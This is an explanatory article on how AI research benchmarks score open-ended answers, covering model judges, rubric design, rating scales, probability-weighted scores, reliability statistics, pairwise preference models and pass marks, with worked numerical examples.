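# Grading open-ended research answers on continuous scales in AI benchmarks

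## From a free-form answer to a benchmark score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring the answers. Researchers use it to compare systems by running them through the same tasks and publishing the scores in a ranked table. A system can be a bare language model, an agent that searches the web, or a particular method of prompting. For a long time, most tasks had short answers that a program could check against a key. Many newer benchmarks instead set research work, such as writing a literature report or planning an experiment. Such tasks can have many good answers, so a grader (a person or, to save money, another language model) scores each answer on a graded scale. Error enters that score at several points, and a gap between two systems is meaningful only if it is large enough relative to the error.

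### Why an answer key fails

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from OpenAI, includes both short-answer and open-ended questions. One of its olympiad problems describes two experiments on a gene, and the system must name the process that drives the gene's alternative splicing. The answer is "RNA polymerase elongation rate", and the grader only has to decide whether the system wrote that or something equivalent. In one of its research problems, the system must explain why chemists would make a conductive polymer in two stages, how the second stage works, and what gives the material its electronic properties, so the grader can't judge the answer by checking it against a single phrase.

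*Idea2Plan* (Huang, Cucerzan et al., 2025) sets a still more open task. The system receives a short research idea from a published paper and has to write a plan for carrying it out. One idea is to test whether jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model past its safety refusals, also damage the model's ability to give useful answers. This involves training a model to refuse harmless questions with known answers, jailbreaking it, and measuring how far its performance drops. The source paper calls that drop the "jailbreak tax". GPT-5's plan included a measure called "Conditional Answer Correctness", which is the accuracy among responses that are not refusals. A program searching for the source paper's term would have failed the plan on this point, but the model judge (a language model acting as grader) accepted it. Sound plans can also differ in more important ways than names, such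 as the datasets they use, the access to the model they assume attackers have, and the measures they report.

The four main kinds of task are experiment plans, literature reports, scientific sub-problems and critiques of arguments. Literature reports are the longest. Those that Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, collected from Google's research agent averaged about 7,500 words. Scientific sub-problems, like the polymer question, are pieces of a larger project that take a specialist at least three to five hours, and parts of the solution often have a definite right form. Critiques of arguments give graders the least to check against. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, gathered 951 critiques on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety, and experts rated each from 0 to 1 on several qualities. The dataset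 relies on the fact that a careful reader can often tell whether a given objection to utilitarianism, for example, is a good one, even though nobody can look up whether utilitarianism is true.

### From task to ranking

The first step is choosing the tasks. Huang and colleagues drew 200 papers at random from those that a leading machine-learning conference had singled out in 2025. They excluded papers that had appeared online before the models' training data ended, because a model trained on a paper could reproduce its method from memory. A different sample of 200 papers would have produced somewhat different scores. The choice of tasks can also favor some models over others. Wang and colleagues discarded problems that OpenAI's models solved during development, so they expect the finished benchmark to be biased against those models.

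Next, each system writes its answers, which would differ on a second run, so Huang and colleagues averaged three runs per paper, and Wang and colleagues averaged thirty on their research problems. Scores also depend on the settings: GPT-5.2 went from 18% to 25% on those problems when the researchers let it reason for longer.

The grader then gives a verdict, which may be a holistic score (one number for the whole answer), a pairwise preference (which of two answers is better), or a set of judgments on a rubric (a list of criteria that a good answer should meet). Huang and colleagues used yes/no questions, such as whether the plan defines a measure of usefulness after a successful jailbreak. Even on questions this narrow, two people who marked the same 30 plans agreed only 88.4% of the time. Broader judgments leave more room for disagreement. Four experts rated how strongly one critique in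 Cooper and colleagues' dataset hit its target at 0.55, 0.63, 0.67 and 0.94, although their overall ratings of the same critique all fell between 0.27 and 0.35.

A verdict can also be plainly wrong. One argument in that dataset tries to derive a moral duty from facts alone. It says that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Two experts rated the critique's strength at 0 and a third at 0.1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9, one of its largest mistakes on the dataset.

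A benchmark has to combine the verdicts on an answer into a task score, the number that the answer receives on one task. Huang and colleagues take the share of questions satisfied in each section of the rubric and average the sections, so a section with two questions counts as much as a section with eight. Suppose a rubric had just those two sections, and a plan satisfied one question in the first and all eight in the second. Averaging the sections gives 75%, while counting questions gives 90%. Both calculations are valid, so someone has to decide which one better reflects the quality of a plan. Wang and colleagues add a threshold. They count an answer as a success if it earns seven of ten rubric points, so an answer that earns six and a half gets the same score as a blank one.

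Averaging the task scores gives the benchmark score, and sorting the systems by benchmark score gives the ranking. A ranking doesn't show how large the gaps between systems are or how uncertain those gaps are. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) regraded three systems on ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research. The benchmark's original judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had put OpenAI's system at the top, just ahead of Google's, 70.3% to 69.3%. Google's system led 69.2% to 62.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, and 81.0% to 77.1% with Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's score differed by 15 points between the two newer judges.

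### Reliability, validity and kinds of error

Research ability is what social scientists call a construct, a quantity that nobody can measure directly the way they can measure height (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). A score for it can therefore be unreliable or invalid. Reliability is how far scores would stay the same if similar tasks, runs or graders replaced the ones used. Validity is how well scores reflect the quality they are meant to measure, which depends partly on whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of that quality (*Measuring what Matters*, 2025).

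A grader that awarded one point per hundred words would be perfectly reliable, because it would give the same report the same score every time, but its scores would be useless as a measure of research. Reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes about benchmarks in general.

Averaging scores over repeated runs reduces random error, which scatters them in both directions, but not systematic error, which pushes them the same way each time. *PaperGym* (2026), a project on research plans, tested four model judges over five runs each. All four were highly consistent with themselves, and the stronger models were stricter. As an invented example, suppose one judge gives a plan 70, 72 and 68 on three runs while a stricter judge gives it 60, 61 and 59. The scatter of a point or two around each judge's average is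 random, and more runs would reduce its effect, but the ten-point gap between the averages is systematic and would remain.

Whether a systematic error matters depends on what the score is for. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) treats each score as a sum of parts, which in words comes to:

score = overall average + system + task + judge + interactions among these + run-to-run noise

If a strict judge takes ten points off every system, the gaps between systems don't change, but if it takes ten points off one system and five off another, it changes the gap between them by five points. This is a system-by-judge interaction, the tendency of a particular judge to favour or penalise a particular system, and it can be reduced only by adding judges, not tasks.

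Quantifying any of this starts with variance, the standard measure of spread. For example, task scores of 50, 70 and 90 have an average of 70, so their distances from the average are 20, 0 and 20. The variance is the sum of the squared distances divided by one less than the number of scores, which here is 800 divided by 2, or 400. Its square root, 20 points, is the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical task score lies from the average.

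An average varies less than the scores that go into it. Its standard error is the typical distance between the measured average and the value that unlimited data of the same kind would give. For independent tasks, this equals the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. With a standard deviation of 20 points and 100 tasks, the standard error is 2 points, so a benchmark score of 70% has a 95% margin of about 4 points either way. Halving that margin takes 400 tasks. Like *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), this calculation assumes that the tasks are a sample from a much larger, unseen set. Tasks that come in related groups need an adjusted formula. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that a review of 445 benchmark articles from 2018 to 2024 found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

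The standard error describes an average. To measure the quality of the grading itself, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between answers rather than from graders or noise. If real differences contribute a variance of 300 and grading noise contributes 100, the ICC is 300 divided by 400, or 0.75. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on grading language learners' responses with AI models, uses a closely related ratio. The ICC depends on the set of answers as well as the grader. If the same grader scores answers of nearly equal quality, with a real variance of only 25, the ICC falls to 25 divided by 125, or 0.2, even though the grading noise is unchanged. A grader that reliably separates good answers from terrible ones may therefore be little help in separating two good ones.

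### A century of grading free text

These ideas are older than AI, and much of the early evidence comes from school essays. In 1912 Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent the same two English papers to 200 teachers, and the marks for a single paper differed by as much as 35 or 40 points. Meadows and Billington, in a review of research on marking, report that mathematics marks varied even more, contrary to Starch and Elliott's expectations, and that the pair attributed this partly to some teachers penalising untidy work.

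In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had 53 readers from six fields grade 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-grade scale, with no common instructions. On 94% of the papers, the readers used at least seven of the nine grades. More than half the variability was random or came from one reader's personal taste, and most of the systematic differences came from a few "schools of thought" about good writing. Training does not always remove such disagreement. In *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English*, Brimi (2011) gave one student paper to teachers who had all trained in the same marking scheme, and 73 of them returned scores from 50 to 96 out of 100. Both studies used student writing rather than research, so their numbers do not carry over to AI benchmarks, but the problem of graders disagreeing does.

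Examining bodies responded with shared scales, two independent readers, and often a third when the two disagreed. Computer scientists at first tried to do without readers. From the 1960s, programs graded essays by surface features such as length. Later benchmarks for long answers measured how much a system's text overlapped with a reference answer. ROUGE-L, a common measure of overlap, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) found that trivial answers scored nearly as well on ROUGE-L as strong ones, partly because a question like "What causes traffic?" has many plausible answers. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) compared a range of automatic metrics with human preferences and found that all of them agreed with people much less than people agreed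 with each other. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) found that an answer's style and length could bias automatic metrics. All three studies used general questions, but answers to research questions can vary at least as much.

Language models can help grade free-form answers because they can recognise a good idea under an unfamiliar name. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which dealt with general chat, included a prompt instructing the judge to explain its assessment and then rate the response from 1 to 10. Such a score is easy to produce but gives little information about why the response received it.

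In 2025 and 2026 many research benchmarks therefore turned to rubrics. Experts wrote them for FrontierScience and ResearchRubrics, while Huang and colleagues had a model derive them from the original papers. The judge still grades the answers, but its task is narrower. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives one reason to expect better verdicts with rubrics: the grader sees the rubric but the system writing the plan does not, so checking the plan is easier than writing it.

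On the 101 tasks of ResearchRubrics, Google's Gemini Deep Research scored 67.7% and OpenAI's Deep Research scored 66.4%. Although these scores look precise, the 1.3-point difference may not mean that Gemini Deep Research is the better system.

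## Asking a grader for a number or a preference

To get a holistic score, benchmark designers write a prompt containing the task, the answer and instructions for the model judge. They have to choose the range of scores and whether to allow fractions, and define the points on the scale. These choices can change the score the same answer receives.

### Writing the question

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) had a judge score plans for AI alignment experiments from 0 to 100. A score of 0 meant a plan that an uninformed outsider might write, 50 meant the work of a median alignment researcher, and 100 meant the work of a world-class one. Without such descriptions, called anchors, a score of 70 could mean a bare pass to one judge and excellent work to another.

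Designers can describe every level of a scale or only some. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) does both. One scale grades how well a proposal's method fits its research question from 1 to 5, and all five levels are described. A 5 means that the method addresses every aspect of the question, a 3 that it addresses only part of it, and a 1 that it does not logically address it at all. A second scale, from 0 to 10, rates how similar each proposal is to papers published later, but only 0, 3, 5, 7 and 10 are described. A 5 is "related with some overlapping ideas" and a 7 is a "very similar direction", so the judge has to decide what a 6 means.

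Instructions can also push scores toward a particular level. In the 1-to-5 prompt, the researchers told the judge that most proposals have flaws, that a 5 should be rare and that an average proposal should score around 3. This discourages generous grading, but if many proposals then score 3, the instruction may be as much the reason as the proposals themselves.

The same prompt can raise one judge's scores and lower another's. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) tested nine prompting strategies on four judges, which graded translations, summaries, factual answers and mathematical solutions from 1 to 5. Translating the instructions into the language of the answer raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32 on the same inputs. The study did not include research writing, but its results are a good reason to test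 a prompt on the judge that will use it.

### Why scores bunch

Judges often give the same score to answers that differ in quality. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) noticed this in *G-EVAL* when they used OpenAI's models to grade summaries and dialogue. One score usually dominated, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the judges mostly gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals.

Some of the bunching seems to come from the numerals themselves. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that when small models graded texts for coherence on a range from 2 to 6, Llama judges tended to give a 4 and Qwen judges a 2. On a range from 0 to 4, the Qwen judges still favored 2, although people most often gave a 3. Since 2 is the lowest score on one range and the middle of the other, the Qwen judges' scores probably did not reflect a stable assessment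 of the texts.

Scores can also bunch together because the answers are good. When Mehrabi and colleagues had judges grade reference answers written by people, average scores on some tasks were above 4.5 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones.

A wider range helps only if the judge uses the extra values. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o score pairs of responses, mostly to general chat and reasoning prompts. When they took its most likely score for each response, 17% of pairs tied on a nine-level scale and 20% tied on a 99-level scale. Ye and Benton instead told Claude Opus 4.1, which was grading short stories from 0 to 100, not to give only round numbers and to make even differences of one or two points meaningful. When it graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard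 deviation of 4 to 5 points, so a one-point difference between two single scores meant very little.

### A continuous score from the judge's probabilities

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Just before it writes a rating, it therefore has a probability for every rating on the scale. The usual method keeps the most likely rating and throws away the rest. In G-Eval, Liu, Iter and colleagues used them all, by taking the expected value:

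score = sum of (each rating × its probability)

Suppose a judge reading a literature report assigns probabilities of 20% to a rating of 3, 70% to a 4 and 10% to a 5. The expected value is 0.6 + 2.8 + 0.5, or 3.9. For a second report, the probabilities are 5%, 60% and 35%, which gives 0.15 + 2.4 + 1.75, or 4.3. The most likely rating is 4 for both reports, so the usual method would give them the same score. *TrustJudge* (2025) attributes many of the mismatches between a judge's scores and its direct comparisons to this loss of information.

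The method needs the model's probabilities, which some companies don't provide. GPT-4's were not available when Liu, Iter and colleagues tested it, so they sampled 20 ratings of each text and used the share at each level. Sampling adds some noise. For the first report above, the average of 20 ratings would have a standard error of about 0.12 points. Some newer models still don't expose their probabilities. *RubricRefine* (2026), a paper on AI agents that use software tools, includes expected scores over a scale of 20 letter grades for three models but not for o3-mini, because its probabilities are unavailable.

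The original gain from probability weighting was small. Liu, Iter and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with human ratings of news summaries using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.514 with the weighting and 0.502 without it. Wang, Zhang and Choi found clearer benefits on chat and reasoning prompts. Across four judges and several ways of asking, choosing the response with the higher expected score matched human preferences better than using the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. With GPT-4o scoring each response separately, accuracy on one benchmark rose from 84% to 88%. Ties explained most of the difference. When GPT-4o's most likely scores for two responses were equal, the response with the higher expected score was still the preferred one 72% of the time.

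Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, tested six small judges on summaries, dialogue, reasoning and translations, and also found that expected scores usually did better. They proved that the expected value has the smallest average squared error if the judge's probabilities match the distribution of human scores, but did not establish that real judges meet this condition.

Often the probabilities are too lopsided to add much. If a judge gives 99% to a 4 and 1% to a 3, the expected value is 3.99, which is almost the same as 4. *Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM* (2024) describes judges that put nearly 100% on one rating. The remedy there was a very high temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities. Reasoning before scoring makes the problem worse. When Wang, Zhang and Choi asked GPT-4o for a brief explanation first, the typical spread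 of its ratings on one set of chat prompts fell from about 0.9 of a level to 0.3 on the nine-level scale. Dropping the explanation usually improved accuracy. I would be wary of doing that for research answers, since a judge may need to work through a long report before it can grade it.

An expected value can also hide what the judge was unsure about. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) represents a human score of 3.7 as 30% on level 3 and 70% on level 4, which describes a fairly good answer. A judge that put 32.5% on level 1 and 67.5% on level 5 would also produce 3.7. This could happen if an experiment plan is either excellent or worthless, depending on one technical claim that the judge can't verify. The spread of the probabilities would distinguish the two cases.

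### Which range to use

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared scores from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They allowed fractions on all three scales, so the scales differed only in their upper limit. The study used six benchmarks and six model judges, from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-4o. To compare the judges with people, the researchers had twelve graduate students each score the same 150 items, 25 from each benchmark, on all three scales, with about a week or more between scales. They then compared the students' average score for each item with the judges' average.

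They measured agreement with a version of the ICC that also falls when one side scores consistently higher than the other. Over all 150 items it was highest on 0–5 and lowest on 0–10, but the individual benchmarks varied:

| Benchmark | What the graders scored | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| MoralChoice | Choices in moral scenarios | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
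| ToxiGen | Toxicity of a text | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| SummEval | News summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness of answers | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | Responses to general requests | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All items | | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

None of these is a research benchmark. MT-Bench and SummEval come closest because they involve judging the quality of open-ended text, and agreement on both was far below the overall figure. On MT-Bench, the 0–10 scale did best. The ICC depends on how much the items differ as well as on the size of the judges' errors, so the low ICCs don't necessarily mean that the errors were unusually large. On the 0–5 scale, the average gap between judges and people was smaller on MT-Bench (8.5% of the range) than on STS-B (10.2%).

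The advantage of 0–5 is modest. Over all items, the average gap between the model judges' scores and people's scores was 11.1% of the range on 0–5, 11.5% on 0–100 and 12.2% on 0–10, and the published tables give no margin of error for the differences between ranges. The weak result for 0–10 may be partly due to the six male students, who agreed with one another less on that range (0.836) than on 0–5 (0.904) or 0–100 (0.898), while the model judges agreed with one another about equally well on all three. When Li and colleagues reran two of the judges at four temperatures, 0–5 was always best or within 0.006 of the best, while 0–100 came last in three of the eight runs.

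The evidence is firmer that scores on one range do not convert neatly into scores on another, so a judge that gives an answer 7 out of 10 might not give it 70 out of 100. Li and colleagues also had each judge score the full benchmarks on all three ranges, then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. If a judge's scores differed only in range, the rescaled scores would match. The average ICC across ranges was 0.958 on MoralChoice but 0.740 on MT-Bench, where Mistral 7B's was only 0.479.

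Liu, James and colleagues tested five scoring ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, on 30 combinations of judge and dataset, and each range was best at least once. In a further test on 24 combinations, a fixed 1–10 scale had an average Spearman correlation with human scores of 0.181, compared with 0.149 for 1–5. Using other graded examples to choose the range for each combination gave 0.187. The judges were small and the tasks were not research, so the disagreement with Li and colleagues matters more than the exact correlations. Designers of a research benchmark can't assume that 0–5 is best, but they can try several ranges on a sample of answers that experts have graded.

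### Ordinal and interval scales

Even if a judge always picks the right level, averaging ratings from 1 to 5 assumes that moving from 2 to 3 is worth exactly as much as moving from 4 to 5. This is true of an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, where equal steps mean equal differences. Ratings from 1 to 5 are at least ordinal, but an ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race, where second place may be a moment or an hour ahead of third.

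The numbers assigned to a scale's levels can decide which system wins. Suppose System A's answers to two tasks score 3 and 3, while System B's score 2 and 5. B leads with an average of 3.5 to A's 3. Now suppose the designers decide that the top two levels are only slightly better than level 3, and relabel level 4 as 3.2 and level 5 as 3.5. The levels are in the same order and each answer is still at the same level, but B's average is now 2.75, so A leads with 3.

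Anchors rarely show that a scale is interval, meaning that its steps are equal. On the similarity scale that Wang, Jiang and colleagues used, a completely unrelated proposal is three points below one in the same broad area, and a very similar direction is also three points below a nearly identical proposal. The descriptions don't show that these two gaps are equal, but averaging the scores treats them as equal. Expected values are continuous, but they have the same weakness because they are calculated by multiplying each level's number by its probability and adding the results. With the relabelled levels, the literature report that scored 3.9 above would score 3.19.

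Some rankings of two systems stay the same whatever numbers are assigned to the levels, as long as higher levels get higher numbers. This happens when one system's share of answers at or above each level is never smaller than the other's, and is larger for at least one level. Systems A and B don't meet this condition, because A has more answers at level 3 or above and B has more at level 5. In such cases, the designers have to decide how much an outstanding answer should compensate for a poor one.

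### Preferences and the Bradley–Terry model

Graders can say which of two answers is better instead of giving each one a number. Wang, Jiang and colleagues asked graduate students with reviewing experience to compare their system's research proposals with proposals derived from published papers, without telling them which was which. Three students judged each of 60 pairs. By majority vote on overall quality, the system won 25, lost 25 and tied 10. All three students agreed on fewer than 12% of the pairs.

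Model judges can make the same comparisons, although researchers usually show each pair in both orders because a judge may favor one position. Finer choices do not necessarily help here either. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested judges with two, three or five possible verdicts, with the five running from "much better" to "much worse", and two worked best overall.

To turn many such verdicts into a continuous scale, researchers often use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each system a strength, written here as a for System A and b for System B, and assumes that:

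P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Here exp is the exponential function. The win rate depends only on the gap between the two strengths. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 0.2 gives about 55%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. A computer finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable.

The model can also predict the results of comparisons nobody has made. If A beats B 60% of the time, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If B beats C 70% of the time, the odds are about 2.33. The model multiplies these to get odds of 3.5 that A beats C, a win rate of 78%. Equal gaps between scores multiply the odds by the same factor, so if the model fits, the scores form an interval scale of preference.

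Scores estimated from pairwise preferences measure how consistently graders prefer one answer, not how much better it is, so they don't form an interval scale of quality. If two literature reports are identical except for one extra spelling mistake, and every grader notices it, the cleaner report wins every time and the estimated gap grows without limit, even though the reports are almost equally useful. A much more important difference that divides expert opinion could produce a gap of 0.2.

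Preferences also don't show how good a system is in absolute terms. Adding 10 to every system's estimated strength leaves all the predicted win rates unchanged, so a system can rank first even if none of its experiment plans would work. A rating with a clear anchor, such as "a competent researcher could carry out this plan", can at least show that every system failed.

Finally, the results can depend on which opponents are in the pool. The model assumes that systems can be ranked on a single scale of strength, but preferences can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This could happen if one system's reports are the most accurate, another's the most complete and a third's the clearest, and graders weigh those qualities differently for each pair. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies that found such cycles in model judges' verdicts. If each system in the cycle wins 60%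 of the time and every pair meets equally often, the model gives all three the same strength and predicts 50% for every match. Adding a fourth system that performs the same as C against A and B, and ties with C, puts B at the top and A at the bottom, although A still beats B 60% of the time.

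## Building a score from a rubric

A rubric splits the grading of an answer into smaller judgments. Someone writes the criteria and gives each one a weight, a judge grades the answer on each criterion, and a formula combines those grades into a task score. Choices at every step affect the result, so answers that score 60% on two different benchmarks can differ greatly in quality.

### Writing the criteria

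ResearchRubrics (Sharma et al.) contains 101 prompts that ask for long reports on subjects from machine learning to consumer purchases, with 2,593 criteria for grading them, or about 26 per prompt. One person drafted each prompt and its criteria, a second reviewed them and worked through changes with the first, and a third made a final independent check. No language model wrote any of the criteria, and the benchmark took more than 2,800 hours of work. The paper describes everyone involved as an expert, meaning someone with a strong science or engineering background who is good at designing tasks, not a specialist in the prompt's subject. They worked only on subjects they knew, but their criteria for a history question may still differ from what a historian would look for.

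Some criteria cover what the prompt explicitly requests. Others cover what an informed reader would expect even if the prompt didn't ask for it, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. The rest cover how well the report connects its sources, cites evidence, communicates and follows instructions.

Each criterion has a weight from −5 to +5, positive for good features and negative for errors. Criteria weighted 4 or 5 are mandatory, and Sharma and colleagues consider an answer fundamentally flawed if it misses one. Criteria weighted 1 to 3 are optional features that separate strong answers from adequate ones.

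In *PanCanBench*, Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) used a different procedure for patients' questions about pancreatic cancer, which are not research tasks. Two oncology fellows independently wrote criteria for each question. A model merged the criteria that meant the same thing, and a third fellow decided which to keep and how many points each was worth. The researchers also had two model judges grade the same answers with each fellow's draft rubric. If the scores differed by more than 20 points out of 100, a model rewrote the rubric to make it clearer. This can expose ambiguous wording, but not a criterion that both judges misread in the same way.

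### From verdicts to a task score

In ResearchRubrics, the judge decides whether an answer satisfies each criterion (1), partially satisfies it (0.5) or does not satisfy it (0). The formula is:

task score = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of the positive weights

Suppose a rubric for a literature report on a drug has four criteria. The report should identify the main trials (+5), explain why their results conflict (+3) and note who paid for them (+2), and it loses points if it treats a retracted paper as sound evidence (−4). One report identifies the trials and partly explains the conflict, but ignores the funding and relies on a retracted paper. With half credit for the explanation, its score is (5 + 1.5 + 0 − 4) / 10, or 0.25. Without partial credit, the explanation earns nothing and the score is (5 − 4) / 10, or 0.10.

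The negative weight appears only in the numerator, so a report scores 1 if it meets every requirement and makes none of the listed errors. The formula also allows negative scores. A report that met no requirements and relied on the retracted paper would get −0.4.

The penalty for an error also depends on the rubric's total positive weight. The retracted paper lowers the score by 40 percentage points here because the positive weights total 10. If they totalled 80, the same weight of −4 would lower it by only five points. Unless designers adjust for this, they penalise the same mistake more harshly on tasks with short rubrics.

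A large weight also doesn't make a requirement mandatory. A report that failed to identify the main trials but met the other two requirements and made no errors would score 0.5, even though it lacked something Sharma and colleagues consider essential. They acknowledge that a score of 60% might reflect either dangerous gaps in the basics or a sound answer without much polish. Designers could separate the two cases by reporting the share of mandatory criteria met, or by capping the score of any answer that misses one.

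### Two verdicts or three

Sharma and colleagues scored three commercial research agents with partial credit and then without it, by counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied":

| System | With partial credit | Without partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 56.6% | 48.7% |

The order stayed the same, and the gap between the top two grew from 1.3 to 1.8 points. Removing partial credit can also make grading more lenient, because an answer that partly contains an error receives half the penalty under the three-verdict scheme and none under the two-verdict scheme.

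Sharma and colleagues compared the verdicts of three judges, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with those of nine annotators who ruled on the criteria for 303 reports. They measured agreement with macro F1. For each verdict, precision is the share of the judge's uses of it that the annotators agreed with, and recall is the share of the annotators' uses that the judge matched. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all the verdicts, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. Macro F1 was 0.72 to 0.76 with two possible verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three, depending on the judge and the system.

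The figures don't establish Sharma and colleagues' conclusion that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell answers apart. Three-way verdicts are harder to match by chance. If all verdicts were equally common, random guessing would give a macro F1 of about 0.50 with two possible verdicts and 0.33 with three. The judges averaged 0.73 and 0.55, so they covered about 46% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement with two verdicts and 32% with three. Agreement was still worse with three verdicts, but the gap is smaller than in the raw scores.

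Macro F1 also treats every disagreement as equally serious. Confusing "met" with "partly met" counts as much as confusing "met" with "unmet", although it changes the task score by half as much. Here is an invented set of verdicts on 100 criteria of equal weight:

| Experts' verdict | Judge: met | Judge: partly met | Judge: unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 42 | 8 | 0 |
| Partly met | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Unmet | 0 | 6 | 24 |

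With three verdicts, the macro F1 is 0.68. Merging "partly met" into "unmet" raises it to 0.86, an increase about as large as the one in ResearchRubrics. But the judge and the experts disagree 26 times by half a point with three verdicts, and 14 times by a full point with two. If the disagreements are independent, the judge's total typically differs from the experts' by about 2.5 points out of 100 with three verdicts and 3.7 with two. So in this example, using three verdicts gives a more accurate task score despite the lower F1.

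Whether the same is true of ResearchRubrics depends on which verdicts the judges confused. A direct test would calculate every report's task score under both schemes, once from the experts' verdicts and once from the judge's, and see under which scheme the two scores are closer. F1 does not measure how well a scheme tells systems apart. The gaps between systems are slightly wider without partial credit, which offers some support for the two-verdict scheme, but only if the scores did not also become noisier.

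The wording of the criteria also affected F1. Adding short human-written examples, such as a relevant study or policy, raised it by 0.01 to 0.03 with two verdicts and by 0.03 to 0.04 with three. Having a language model rewrite the criteria with extra qualifiers and examples lowered it by 0.19 to 0.22 with two verdicts and by 0.15 to 0.19 with three. Sharma and colleagues think the rewriting changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. If so, some of the apparent errors may be correct verdicts on the changed criteria.

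This is a reason to review models' rewrites more than a reason to avoid using models. Zhao and colleagues also had models polish and merge criteria, but an oncology fellow reviewed the results. They then tested rubrics that GPT-5 wrote from scratch, using the same guidelines and sample answers that the fellows had received. The models stayed in broadly the same order, but their scores were 17.9 points higher on average than with the experts' rubrics, so a percentage score depends partly on who wrote the rubric.

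### Pass marks

The research half of FrontierScience has 60 published questions, 20 each in physics, chemistry and biology. Each has a rubric worth 10 points. The judge, GPT-5, reads the whole rubric, explains its reasoning on each item and returns a single total. Wang and colleagues report the share of answers that score at least seven points, the pass mark. When OpenAI released the benchmark in December 2025, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 tied for first place at 25%. That figure is a year old, so it doesn't show how current models perform.

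A pass mark can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose System A earns 6.5 out of 10 points on each of 60 questions, while System B earns 7 points on 15 questions and nothing on the other 45. With a pass mark of 7, System A has 65% of the available points but a benchmark score of 0%, while System B has 17.5% of the points and a score of 25%. If a solution with an important step missing is useless, System B is better because it solves some problems. A researcher who can easily repair a nearly complete solution would prefer System A.

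The pass mark also hides differences among passing answers, since 7 and 10 count the same, and it makes small grading errors matter more for answers near the mark. The instructions for question writers allow the human and model totals to differ by half a point. That difference would change one answer's result by 5% of the maximum if the benchmark averaged rubric points, but with a pass mark it can change the result from full credit to none. Wang and colleagues note that others could use the average number of points or a different threshold instead. Publishing the average alongside the pass rate would show whether a system's failures were near misses.

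The paper describes each rubric item as a specific pass/fail condition, but its sample rubrics award fractions of a point. One item in the chemistry rubric gives half a point for explaining that the polymer accepts extra electrons easily and half for explaining that the resulting charged state is stable. Another item awards points in thirds. In OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025), a sample rubric about a family of dyes describes three levels for each item. For one item, an answer earns a full point for explaining why the traditional method of making the dyes gives little control over certain positions in the molecule, and half a point for mentioning the method's limits without focusing on those positions. The final result is still a success or a failure, but it can depend on a three-way verdict, and judges and annotators agreed less on verdicts of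 that kind in ResearchRubrics.

### A tree of requirements

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce the experiments in 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. The agents submit code rather than reports, but the rubrics show how to give credit for partial progress on a large project without using a verdict between pass and fail.

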